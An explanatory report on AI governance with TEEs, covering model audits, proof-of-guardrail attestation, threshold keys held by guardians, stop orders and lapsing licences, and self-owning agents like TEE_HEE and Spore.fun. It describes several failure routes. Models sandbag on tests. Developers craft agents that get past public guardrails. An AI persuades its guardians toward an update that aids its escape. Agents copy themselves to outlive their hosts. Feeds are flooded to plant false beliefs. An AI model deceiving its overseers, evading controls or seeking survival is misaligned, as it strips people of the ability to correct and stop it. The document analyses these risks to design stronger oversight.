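At the TEE's speed, an audit of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices in their results imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the ordinary processor without a TEE. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and they estimated that a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times. Verma and Drean later measured only small slowdowns on such GPUs, which suggests that the overhead could be lower still.

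Compression is a more awkward problem because the procedure lets a builder audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, on the grounds that the first approximates the second. In the prototype, the two models' knowledge scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, although their input length limits also differed. A hospital should ask for an audit of the exact version it will run. Confidential GPUs now make such an audit more practical.

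The audit result is only as reliable as the hardware, so someone with a signing key stolen through TEE.fail could forge a good score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several makers and letting readers decide which to trust. This makes forgery harder, but a break in any one of the TEEs could reveal the model and the questions. Customers might also extract information about the weights through their prompts.

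Even a sound TEE can't ensure that the test is good, and it would sign a misleading score like any other. The score covers only the questions the auditor thought to ask, and some models can deliberately underperform when tested.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

An audit happens before the hospital uses the model. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, instead attest that a guardrail runs with every answer. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, actions or answers against safety rules. Developers can claim to use one but leave it out, and their customers have no way to tell.

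In this system, the TEE first loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail. It then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the question and the answer. The customer can check that signature in about five milliseconds without seeing the agent.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times, and the customer's check caught every change. This mainly confirms that the signatures and hashes work. The guardrails and the agent took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and each attestation added a tenth of a second. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as without a TEE, because the enclave has to hold all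 its software in memory.

The guardrails themselves performed much worse. Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. Loki, which checks facts, caught 81% of the false statements, and 29% of its alarms were false. A customer could therefore receive a valid proof with a harmful answer. Jin and colleagues say nobody should advertise the system as proof of safety.

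A dishonest developer can also study the guardrail's code, which is public, and design an agent that gets harmful answers past it. Or the private agent might run commands inside the enclave that bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only written prompts from the developer, and no executable code.

In the experiment, both the agent's language model and Llama Guard ran on outside services. The attestation showed that the program had called those services, but not which models they had run. The hospital could avoid this gap by running both models on confidential GPUs in its own container.

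Audits and guardrail proofs depend on questions that somebody chose in advance. If the hospital's agent sent a patient's file to the wrong clinic, last year's audit score and a valid guardrail proof would not explain why. An investigator would want to read the agent's memory and run the same request again. To do that inside the container, they would need new software, and only the builder, whose product is under investigation, could approve it.

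## Who should hold the keys, and what can guardians do with them?

The builder can delay an investigation of its own agent only because nobody else may approve software for the container. The parties could give that approval power to someone else, or require several people to approve software together. Different steps can also have different guardians, the people or bodies whose consent the AI needs.

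### Separate keys for separate powers

A container can check a different key for each thing that people might want to do with the AI inside. For the hospital's agent, the parties might divide the powers like this:

| Power | What the key approves | Possible holder | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Releasing the model's key to a machine | The builder | The builder cuts off a hospital that has paid |
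| Stop | Ending a running session | The hospital or a regulator, each acting alone | A false alarm interrupts care |
| Copy | Running another instance | The builder, plus the hospital if the copy contains records | Copies that nobody is watching |
| Move | Transferring the agent to another site | The builder and the hospital together | The agent ends up beyond the reach of the local courts |
| Update | Changing the software, weights or fixed instructions | The builder, the hospital and an outside reviewer together | Whoever controls updates gains every other power |
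| Inspect | Reading the agent's memory and replaying its requests | An independent investigator, with the hospital's consent | Records or weights leak |

The update key needs the strictest rule. The container's software checks the other keys, so anyone who can replace that software can remove the checks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for chips that enforce rules on AI, suggests that replacing the whole system might require a supermajority of signatures, while a smaller majority could change a setting within an agreed range.

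The builder and the hospital could approve an inspection program before any dispute arose, and give the investigator the key that activates it. The builder could not then veto an inspection when something went wrong.

Commercial systems already divide some of this authority. In NVIDIA's scheme, the machines' operator is responsible for keeping them available but cannot access the model's keys, its unencrypted weights or the running program's memory. A stop key adds little for this operator, who can already switch off the power, but is more useful to a regulator or builder far from the machine.

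### Splitting a key with a polynomial

If only one guardian holds a power, a single theft or accident can make it fail. A threshold key spreads that risk among n holders. Any m of them can use the key together, but fewer cannot, an arrangement usually written "m-of-n".

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 11, and any three of five guardians should be able to recover it. The person splitting the key, called the dealer, picks two random numbers, here 4 and 3, and writes

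f(x) = 11 + 4x + 3x²

The dealer calculates f(x) for each guardian's number, x, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. For example, guardian 2 has f(2) = 11 + 8 + 12 = 31, which leaves a remainder of 14.

| Guardian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1 | 14 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

The secret is f(0), and three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind. For guardians 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

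f(0) = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 42 + 16 = −23

Adding 17 twice gives 11. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer.

Two guardians who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret. From the same formula, guardians 1 and 2 can work out only that the secret is the third share plus 12, again keeping the remainder. The third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different secret, so more computing power would not help them. For a real key, the scheme uses a prime number about 77 digits long instead of 17.

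Secret sharing doesn't protect against the dealer, who knows the key before splitting it. If the builder deals the shares, the hospital has to trust the builder to delete the original key. Guardians can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it.

### Using a key without putting it back together

When three guardians combine their shares on one computer, that computer has the whole key. Whoever controls the computer can copy the key and use it from then on without the guardians.

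Joint decryption avoids this. In several encryption systems, the key holder decrypts by raising a number from the ciphertext, C, to the power of the secret, s. Each guardian can instead raise C to the power of their own share and send only the result. Someone then combines the three results:

C^s = (C^s₁)³ × (C^s₂)⁻³ × C^s₃

These are the multipliers from the example above, now used as exponents in a number system where exponents also wrap around at 17. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to compute s₁ from C^s₁, so the guardians can use the key repeatedly without revealing their shares. Similar methods let them sign a message jointly.

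Some products advertised as needing several approvals do neither of these things. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), on digital-asset custody, describes a common design in which a program counts the approvers' signatures and then signs with a single master key. Anyone who takes over the program or the master key can sign without the approvers. The builder's key broker would have this weakness if it collected guardians' signatures and then released a key it already held. The proposed improvement keeps the master key in its protected device but has the device require a second cryptographic factor, which a thief with enough approvers' keys still couldn't produce.

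Joint decryption protects the model's key only until the key is released into the TEE. After that, a host who breaks the TEE can take the key without any guardian's approval.

An AI agent can hold one of the shares. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes threshold keys as a natural fit for agents that help approve transactions but still need an independent co-signer. The hospital's agent could use its share to start an order for an expensive test, and a clinician would use another to complete it.

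### How many guardians should have to agree?

Guardians can fail in two opposite ways: a lock-out, in which so many lose their keys that nobody can use the AI, and a takeover, in which enough become corrupt that they can do what they like with it.

Suppose each of five guardians has a 5% chance of losing their key and a separate 5% chance of being corrupted, and that no guardian's bad luck affects another's. Under a 3-of-5 rule, either failure takes at least three guardians. The chance of that is

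10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

| Rule | Chance of lock-out | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A single guardian | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5-of-5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

A 3-of-5 rule makes both failures about 40 times less likely than a single guardian does. The other rules make one failure less likely but the other more likely. The hospital could tolerate being locked out of its diagnostic model if the builder could send a new copy, so it might accept 4-of-5. It would be more cautious about using that rule for an agent whose memory exists only inside the container.

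A corrupt guardian can also refuse to cooperate, perhaps to extort money. If refusals count as losses, each guardian has a 9.75% chance of being unavailable, and the risk of lock-out under 3-of-5 rises to 0.8%.

#### When guardians fail together

These figures assume independence, and real guardians often share an employer, a legal system or a brand of software. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a single event that corrupts all five, such as a flaw in the device on which they all keep their shares. The risk of takeover under 3-of-5 becomes

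0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011

That is nearly ten times the earlier figure. Moving to a 4-of-5 threshold only lowers the risk to 1%, because the shared event still gives the attacker every key. The parties would gain more from replacing a guardian's software, or choosing a guardian in another country, than from changing the threshold.

If three of the five guardians work for the builder, its management can satisfy a 3-of-5 rule with one instruction. A government that can give orders to the builder can do the same.

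### Four ways to choose guardians

#### The builder and a custodian

Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the builder and the custodian who releases the key both sign the policy, so neither can change it alone. These signatures don't make the model's key a threshold key, though, and if the custodian's service holds that key alone, a dishonest custodian could run altered software that ignores the policy. The hospital is not a required signatory, so it would have to negotiate a say in the contract or become the custodian, which the builder would probably refuse.

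#### Five people chosen by the owner

One developer's published scheme for AI assistants derives a signing key from 24 English words and splits the words into five shares, any three of which are enough to recover all 24. The key signs the assistant's memories, so that the owner can rebuild the same assistant with another supplier. For a company, the developer suggests giving one share each to its technology operator, an executive, an outside lawyer and a relative of the executive, and keeping the fifth in a safe-deposit box.

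This protects well against fire and forgetfulness. The holders are less independent than they look, since the company employs or pays three of them and the executive is close to a fourth. The safe-deposit box can't refuse a suspicious request. Recovery also puts the full set of words in one place, so the owner should do it on a machine that nobody else controls.

#### A regulator, a court or several states

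A builder loses money when it stops its own model and might hesitate in an emergency, which is one argument for giving the power to a public body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights while it is still in training. The developer could train and test the model but would need a decryption key to deploy it elsewhere. A national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators would issue that key, and several parties might have to release it jointly. A court could fill the same role, although a judge who had to rule within minutes would need technical staff on call.

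The plan requires new chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that developing the mechanism would take one to five years. They acknowledge that it would not stop the original developer from misusing the model internally.

A regulator with such a key could abuse it, for instance by blocking a foreign competitor. To limit this danger in a global system, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends that several major states approve and sign every rule, so that chips enforce only what those states agreed on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the signatures would give states a lasting say over how others use AI, though a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave the system by making chips without the controls. This would do little to help the hospital in a disagreement with the builder,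 because a body built for international security would have little interest in one diagnostic model.

#### A vote on a blockchain

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members govern a program on a blockchain, usually by voting. OutLayer's *MPC Vaults* describes a commercial service that uses a DAO to guard the keys and secrets of AI agents. A network of machines jointly computes a master secret without any of them ever assembling it. The DAO's program allows this secret to be released only to a TEE that passes attestation, so OutLayer's own staff can't request it from an ordinary computer.

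The TEE, however, receives the whole master secret and derives the customers' keys from it. It runs on Intel TDX, which TEE.fail broke, so an attacker with physical access to the machine might be able to bypass both the network and the DAO.

Customers can instead have a vault with its own master secret and the right to leave. The customer announces an exit, waits a period fixed in advance (one to 30 days), and then gets sole control. Anyone can watch the countdown. OutLayer tells people who deposit funds with such a customer to treat the waiting period as their warning before the customer could take the money. If the hospital owned the vault, the builder would face a similar problem, because the hospital could dismiss the guardians after a delay. This kind of vault is better suited to the customer's own secrets, such as an agent's passwords, than to a supplier's weights.

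### How guardians fail

#### Coercion

An AI or a criminal that knows the guardians' names can threaten them, and a government can give them orders. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes keeping the guardians anonymous to make such threats harder. But then the hospital can't check that they work for different employers, and the public can't hold them to account. Anonymity would be hard to justify for a regulator.

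Placing guardians in several countries makes it harder for any one government to compel enough of them. A compulsory delay also helps. If three guardians are threatened into signing a request to copy the agent, and the container announces the request publicly and waits a week, the other two have time to object. Requests to stop the agent would need to be exempt from the delay, since they may be urgent.

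#### Collusion

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a system in which several people must sign an order that governs whether an AI agent stays halted. In one test, an attacker had one guardian's key and forged a second signature. In another, the attacker submitted the same key twice. The system rejected every attempt across 1,000 events. This confirms that the program counts signatures properly, but the result doesn't extend to two guardians who agree to cheat, because their signatures would be valid.

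No threshold can stop a large enough group of guardians from colluding. With Shamir's method, they can meet privately and rebuild the key without leaving a trace. A guardian could also rent out a key without handing it over, by locking it in a TEE programmed to sign for whoever pays.

Detection is also difficult because secret approvals are hard to rule out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a signature easily proves that someone approved an update, but that proving nobody approved one would probably take hardware evidence from every device that contains the key. The container could reduce the problem by accepting only approvals that already appear in a public log. Guardians could still collude, but everyone else could see their approvals.

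#### Persuasion by the AI

The guardians who judge an AI by its output are also the people it has the best opportunity to influence. It could give a guardian good advice for two years and then recommend a harmless-looking update that would help it escape, without ever asking to be freed.

One suggestion from an online discussion of AI boxes was to hire guardians whose employer could better any offer the AI made them. The employer would have to judge correctly both what each guardian wanted and what the AI could offer, but people don't know what a very capable system could offer.

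Limiting what a guardian can do is more dependable, because someone who can stop the hospital's agent but not copy it can't be talked into copying it. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano similarly suggests that digital people might deny themselves the ability to inspect their own code, which would make it harder to talk them into handing it over. The people who read the agent's output every day could have the stop key, while others who never communicate with it approve copies and updates. The approvers would have to rely on reports, and the AI might influence whoever writes them.

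#### Lost keys

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its own election because nobody could count the votes. It had split the decryption key among three trustees and required all three shares, so that no two trustees could collude to learn or alter the result. Then one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his share, in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

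Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association is switching to a 2-of-3 rule. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, the switch lowers the risk of lock-out from 14% to 0.7%. If each also has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that enough of them are corrupt to misuse the keys rises from about 0.01% to 0.7%. That looks like a sensible tradeoff for an election, though it weakens the protection against corrupt trustees that the original rule was meant to provide.

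After a lock-out, the association could hold another vote, and the hospital could get another copy of a diagnostic model from the builder. But if the hospital's agent had kept two years of notes on patients only in the container, those notes would be lost. Backing up each key share reduces this risk but gives thieves more places to steal one.

#### Death and succession

Guardians retire, die and change jobs, so a container meant to last needs a way to replace them. Shamir's method allows new shares for the same secret. The dealer, or the guardians acting jointly, adds a second random polynomial whose value at zero is 0. With 5x + x², the earlier example becomes

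11 + 9x + 4x²

Guardians 1, 2 and 3 now hold 7, 11 and 6. Combining these gives 3 × 7 − 3 × 11 + 6 = −6, and adding 17 gives 11, so the secret is unchanged. Suppose guardian 3 has left and kept the old share, 16. Combining it with the new shares of guardians 1 and 2 gives 4 instead of 11. The other guardians must delete their old shares, because any three old shares would still recover the secret.

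Guardians who lose their keys have to be replaced while enough others still hold theirs. If each guardian had a 5% chance per year of losing their key and nobody replaced them, the risk of lock-out under 3-of-5 would reach 32% after ten years. With a yearly check and prompt replacement, it would be about 1.2% over the same period. The check could be as simple as asking each guardian to take part in a test signature.

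The parties also have to decide who appoints successors. If the guardians choose them by the same 3-of-5 vote, three corrupt guardians can fill every vacancy with allies. A court or professional body could make the appointments instead, but it would have indirect control over the AI. *Post-Mortem-Governed Digital Personas* describes a related arrangement for an AI that uses a dead person's letters and recordings to answer questions. Trustees release the material jointly, after delays that the person chose while alive, and a public log makes tampering detectable. The person can settle the rules in advance because the archive no longer changes after their death, whereas a hospital's agent will face decisions that nobody anticipated.

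Organisations can also shut down. If OutLayer's DAO declares that the service has ceased, anyone can start recovering a customer's vault. After a seven-day wait, the customer has seven days to install a new key. Only the customer can finish the process, so a stranger can't seize the vault. But somebody at the hospital would have to notice within those two weeks, and the account that owns the vault would have to be working.

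#### Emergency access

The hospital may not be able to reach three guardians at night, so engineers often add an emergency route, called "break-glass" access. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* says the builder should disable interactive administration in the container and approve any break-glass route separately.

An emergency key that lets one person do everything bypasses the threshold. If that person has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the overall risk of takeover rises from 0.12% to just over 5%. A safer, narrower key would restart only the last approved version, for no more than 72 hours, and alert every guardian when used. The night staff could then restore the diagnostic model but not change or copy it.

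### Stop orders and permission that lapses

Guardians can stop an AI by sending an order to stop, or by giving permission for a limited time and then not renewing it, as the Weight Custody Manifest allows.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send a stop order to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. Petrie therefore proposes a chip, not yet built, containing thousands of small circuits, each of which blocks some essential operation unless it has recent authorisation. Each circuit keeps an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the allowance, each operation lowers it, and the circuit blocks its operation when the allowance reaches zero. To get around this, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging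 the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip like NVIDIA's H100.

| Event | With stop orders only | With permission that lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The host blocks the guardians' messages | The AI keeps running | The AI stops when its permission expires |
| The network fails by accident | The AI keeps running | The AI stops when its permission expires |
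| The guardians see an urgent danger | The AI stops at once, if the order arrives | The AI may run until its permission expires |
| Too many guardians lose their keys | Nobody can stop the AI remotely | The AI stops and can't restart |
| A thief gets the guardians' keys | The thief can stop the AI | The thief can keep it running |

The second row matters most to the hospital. Suppose the hospital's licences last seven days and it renews them daily. If a storm cuts its connection, the diagnostic model will keep working for at least six days. But if the guardians decide the model is dangerous, a hospital that ignores them can also keep using it for six or seven days. A longer licence would keep the model running through longer outages, but it would also let the hospital ignore the guardians for longer.

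Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback for delivering them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a design that would let a chip store several licences and use them in order. Each licence is for a specific chip and has a higher number than the last, so the owner can't use one twice. Four stored weekly licences would keep the hospital's system running for a month without a network, but if the guardians stopped issuing licences, the system could also take up to a month to stop.

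A power cut could be worse than a network failure. In Petrie's main design, the allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts, and a new licence must be issued in response to a random number the chip has just generated. A hospital that lost both power and its connection would be unable to run its diagnostic model after the power returned, even on a working server, until someone brought a licence to it. Storing licences in permanent memory, as the 2024 design does, would avoid this.

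The AI could keep doing some work after its permission runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says a chip with an expired licence could continue at reduced capacity. A hospital could ask for terms that let the model keep reading emergency scans for another month but made it refuse routine ones. The builder would have to put that rule in the measured software and decide how the software could tell real emergencies from routine cases labelled as emergencies.

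Permission can also lapse because an account runs low on money. An OutLayer vault pays a small fee each time it requests its master secret, and must have about 0.3 NEAR (the blockchain's currency) available to do so. The TEE keeps the secret in memory between requests, so an underfunded vault may work for weeks and then fail just after a software upgrade. A hospital would want a warning well before its balance or licence ran out.

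The two methods work well together because guardians can send an order to stop the agent immediately, and the expiry date will still stop it if the host blocks the order. The number of guardians required can also depend on the action. One guardian might be enough to pause the agent for a day, since a mistaken pause is easy to reverse, while restarting it after a longer stop might take three.

Destroying the key is a separate decision because it can't be reversed. As with the encrypted kill switch, guardians can do it by deleting enough shares (three under a 3-of-5 rule), provided no backups exist. *On model weight preservation* discusses when this might be right. It argues that Anthropic should break its commitment to preserve its models' weights if a model is sufficiently dangerous, because an outsider might steal the stored weights or an AI might smuggle them out. If guardians only let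 permission lapse, the encrypted file and that risk remain.

### Copies that no longer need a key

The guardians control the decryption key, so they can't disable a copy that someone has already decrypted. Refusing to renew the hospital's licence, or deleting every share of the key, has no effect on weights that a thief has already read out of the server.

Guardians also can't control the builder's original. A builder normally trains a model in readable form and encrypts a copy for each customer. Guardians with keys to the hospital's copy could shut down that copy, but the builder could still run the same model elsewhere. To control the model as a whole, guardians would need its weights to be encrypted from the start of training, as model locking would require.

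An off-switch in the chips covers more cases, since it applies to whatever the chip is running, including stolen weights. But it works only if the thief uses chips that have it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expects that determined groups will always find some computers without such controls, and that the method can govern only the systems that need the most computing power. A diagnostic model small enough for a hospital's server room would run easily on older chips without the switch.

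## What happens when the AI holds its own keys?

The guardians so far have been people or organisations. A program running in a TEE can also create a key that no person has seen and keep it inside the TEE. If the hospital's agent protected its memory with such a key, neither the hospital nor the builder could open that memory unless the program allowed it.

### How a program can keep a secret from its owner

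The program gets a large random number from the processor and uses it as a private key. It then gets an attestation containing the matching public key, much as the runtime does when it requests a model's key from the broker. An outsider compares the measurement with the published source code and checks that the code never sends the private key out of the TEE. If both checks pass, not even the developers know the key, so anything signed with it must have come from this program, and money sent to the matching wallet can move only if the program signs.

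Keeping the key is harder than making it. A confidential virtual machine normally loses its memory when it restarts, so something has to store the key and decide which program gets it back. In *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), a study of people who build agents that hold their own keys, one developer describes a key-management service in which updates can be controlled by a single key, a group of signers or a vote on a blockchain. Whoever controls updates might approve a new program that exports the AI's key.

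### TEE_HEE, the agent that changed its own password

In 2024, people from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots released TEE_HEE, an agent with its own Ethereum wallet and account on the social network X. They wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts. A person pasted in the model's output for Truth Terminal, an earlier AI account with a large following, so followers had to trust that person not to edit it.

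The wallet was easy, because a private key is all that controls it. The X account took more work, because a person had opened it and knew the password:

1. The developers gave the program in the TEE the login for an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it had generated.
2. It logged in to X, set a new password there, linked the account to that email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
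3. It obtained an access token that let it read and post without a browser, and began posting every 30 minutes.

Right after changing the password, the program requested an attestation containing the account's name. The code made this request only then, so a valid attestation with that name showed that the takeover had happened. An outsider could rebuild the software from the published code and compare measurements, although the announcement still had placeholders in place of some necessary links.

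Humans still had several ways to intervene. Seven days after launch, the program printed the passwords to a log so that its makers could recover the account or pass it to another AI. The makers could also unplug the one machine it ran on, and X could suspend the account.

The model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to various models, and Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to do this faithfully. Anyone who controlled that service could have written the posts. The attestation therefore showed that nobody else had the password, but not that an AI had written the posts.

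Nous Research argues that only hardware can give an AI exclusive ownership of an account. Christiano's obfuscated home would be an exception in theory, but nobody can build a practical one.

### Keys, money, copies and survival

An agent can hold a key and depend on people for everything else. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor pays for the agent and can stop it by cutting off its access. An agent reaches the second level when it controls its own funds and its expected revenue, E[R], covers its costs:

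E[R] ≥ model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Even a profitable agent stops if its only host switches it off. At the third level, the agent rents other machines and starts copies of itself there, so some copies keep running as long as new ones start faster than hosts remove existing ones. At the fourth level, it also rewrites its own methods when markets or platforms change.

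A private key helps an agent reach the second level, since a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require a bank account in a person's name. But a TEE can make the third level harder to reach, because an agent that copies its files to a new machine leaves its sealed key behind unless its program includes a function that passes the key to another TEE. Anyone who read the published code would see that function.

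| Agent | Exclusive keys | Income | Copies | Survives losing its host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | No | Gifts and tokens | No | No |
| TEE_HEE | Yes, for seven days | None described | No | No |
| Spore.fun's agents | Yes, according to their makers | Tokens they issue | They breed new agents | Perhaps, since many operators supply machines |
| The hospital's agent | No | No | Only with approval | No |

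The main obstacle has been earning enough to cover costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite a model developer's estimate of running costs at about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous work. These figures come from different systems, but an agent with those earnings and running costs would have only $32 left for servers, tools, fees and mistakes.

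In 2025, the best agent tested on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, completed 2.5% of them. Models have improved so much since then that this score is out of date. Qu and colleagues also point to problems that a higher score wouldn't solve by itself: no thorough benchmark measures both what an agent earns and what it spends, small errors accumulate over long jobs, and an agent that modifies itself can break things that used to work.

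### What happened on Spore.fun

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, has come closest to combining these abilities. Its agents run in TEEs on Phala's network, where independent operators supply the machines. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, funds itself with the proceeds and can breed new agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) summarises a case study of the project in which some agents survived and others died out, and agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used. The study also found that descendants began to behave differently from one another, and that exposure to social media was enough to make their opinions diverge.

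It also made them easy to deceive. A developer told Hu and colleagues that attackers had flooded an agent's feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent believed it owned that token. The agent read whatever appeared in its feed, so the attackers did not need to break the TEE or steal a key. A hospital agent that reads referral letters has the same weakness, and if it alone controlled its memory, nobody could remove a false entry.

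Accounts differ on whether anyone could stop these agents. Hu and Rong (2026) write in *Sovereign Agents* that even the original developers could not. But the developer in the interview study, which Hu and Rong co-wrote, describes a kill switch that stops an agent after its token's market value has fallen for two weeks. Both accounts could be true if the developers set this rule before launch and can't trigger the switch themselves. The switch would then stop unpopular agents, but not a fraudulent one whose token was rising.

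### Why people build them

Hu and colleagues interviewed eight people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Seven worked on blockchain products, infrastructure or research, and one was an academic. The researchers also analysed eight recorded talks from a 2025 Ethereum conference. They found participants through known developers and those developers' contacts, and acknowledge that this may have produced a group with similar views. The study is a good guide to enthusiasts' hopes and worries, but it can't show how common those opinions are.

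The main motive was distrust of people. One developer said, "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off its tokens. A third argued that people who deposit money with an agent need proof that nobody has built in a back door, and that only a TEE can provide that proof.

The participants disagreed on what counts as a decentralised agent. A manager at a finance company pointed out that the models and most of the interactions still run on centralised services. A game developer said most agents stop working when someone cuts off their data or their access to a model.

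They also worried about losing control. One developer said it is technically very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't start again elsewhere. The same developer wanted human "counsellors" who could veto risky actions. The creator of a social app said its agents had posted material that broke community norms and that nobody could delete.

Hu and colleagues see a paradox here. People build these systems to avoid having to trust an operator, but they then have to trust a language model that makes mistakes, after removing the person who could correct it.

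### Who is responsible for the agent?

Hu and Rong describe six layers, with such an agent at the top: cables, internet protocols, a blockchain, a market for rented computers, the TEE and the agent. The supplier at each layer has a reason to disclaim responsibility for what happens above it. For example, a cable company can't read encrypted traffic, and the owner of a rented machine can't see inside the TEE. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates".

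This conclusion is too strong for agents whose makers are known. One interviewed developer said their team had not issued an agent's token but kept the agent running, and so remained legally responsible for what it did. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The accountability gap does exist when the person who launched the agent is anonymous, bankrupt or dead.

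Hu and Rong present their remedies as research directions. Designers could allow outside intervention under conditions fixed in advance, or write limits into an agent before launch. Regulators could use the agent's need for money and computing as leverage, and the people who run a blockchain could act together. Hu and Rong also suggest "moral entanglement", the idea that people remain responsible for an agent they launched even if they no longer control it. Limits written before launch look the most practical, because a hospital could demand them in a contract.

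Another suggestion is to register agents' identities and reputations, as *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) describes for Ethereum. A registry could help people avoid agents with a bad record, but such an agent could abandon its identity and register a new one unless registration were expensive or tied to something the agent couldn't replace.

### How independent is an agent with its own keys?

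Suppliers that can disclaim responsibility can usually also interrupt the agent. Whether the interruption is permanent depends on how easily the agent can find another supplier.

| Party | What it can do | How the agent could depend on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Revoke the machine's certificate, so that outsiders no longer trust its attestations | Use TEEs from several makers |
| Host | Switch off the machine | Keep copies with other hosts |
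| Model supplier | Close the account, retire the model or change its answers | Run a downloadable model in its own TEE |
| Online platform | Suspend the agent's account | Sign messages with its own key and publish them elsewhere |
| Software author | Include a hidden way to export the key | Use code that outsiders have reviewed |

TEE_HEE depended on the first four. Its key was also only as safe as Intel's hardware, and researchers have since extracted keys from the same type of TEE.

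The model supplier has the most intrusive power over the agent, because it can alter the agent's decisions by changing the model, without touching the agent's keys. If the agent switched to another model to avoid this, it would keep its wallet and memory but might behave like a different agent. It could instead run a downloadable model itself, but it would then need to rent GPUs and earn enough to pay for them.

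### Standards that try to restore some control

Ethereum's developers propose shared rules in documents called ERCs. Two of them contain nearly opposite rules for who controls an encrypted agent.

#### ERC-7857: selling an encrypted agent

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ERC-7857*, treat the agent as property. An NFT, a blockchain token that records ownership of one particular item, represents the agent. Selling an ordinary NFT changes only the record of ownership, so the seller of an encrypted agent would still have its key. With a TEE, an ERC-7857 sale works like this:

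1. The TEE decrypts the agent's model and memory with the old key and encrypts them again with a new one.
2. It encrypts the new key so that only the buyer can read it.
3. The buyer signs a statement that the newly encrypted files are available.
4. A program on the blockchain checks the proofs and records the new owner.

The seller never sees the new key, but the procedure doesn't delete any copy the seller has already decrypted. The buyer gains privacy for whatever the agent learns after the sale. The standard also allows the TEE to be replaced with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In that version, the seller knows the new key. According to the text published by Ethereum, the buyer must encrypt the agent again at its next update, or the seller will be able to read the update too.

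Owners can also let someone use an agent without seeing inside it. This requires a "Sealed Executor", an environment that checks the user's permission and runs the request in secret. Wu and colleagues call it crucial but leave its design out of the standard, so ERC-7857 assumes somebody has already built a working sealed container. The standard's sample code also lets an administrator replace the contract that checks the TEE's signatures, so a dishonest administrator could approve false transfers.

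ERC-7857 was under review in December 2025 and had not reached its final form.

#### ERC-8181: an agent that owns itself

*ERC-8181* (Cyan and Ruderman, 2026) tries to remove the agent's owner. An existing standard gives an NFT its own wallet, controlled by whoever owns the NFT. ERC-8181 moves the NFT into that wallet, so the wallet owns the token that controls it. According to *The Agent That Owns Itself* (Antoine, 2026), only keys authorised beforehand can then act for the agent, each with limited permissions such as spending money or recording the state of its memory. If the developer moves the NFT into its wallet before authorising a key, nobody can ever operate the agent.

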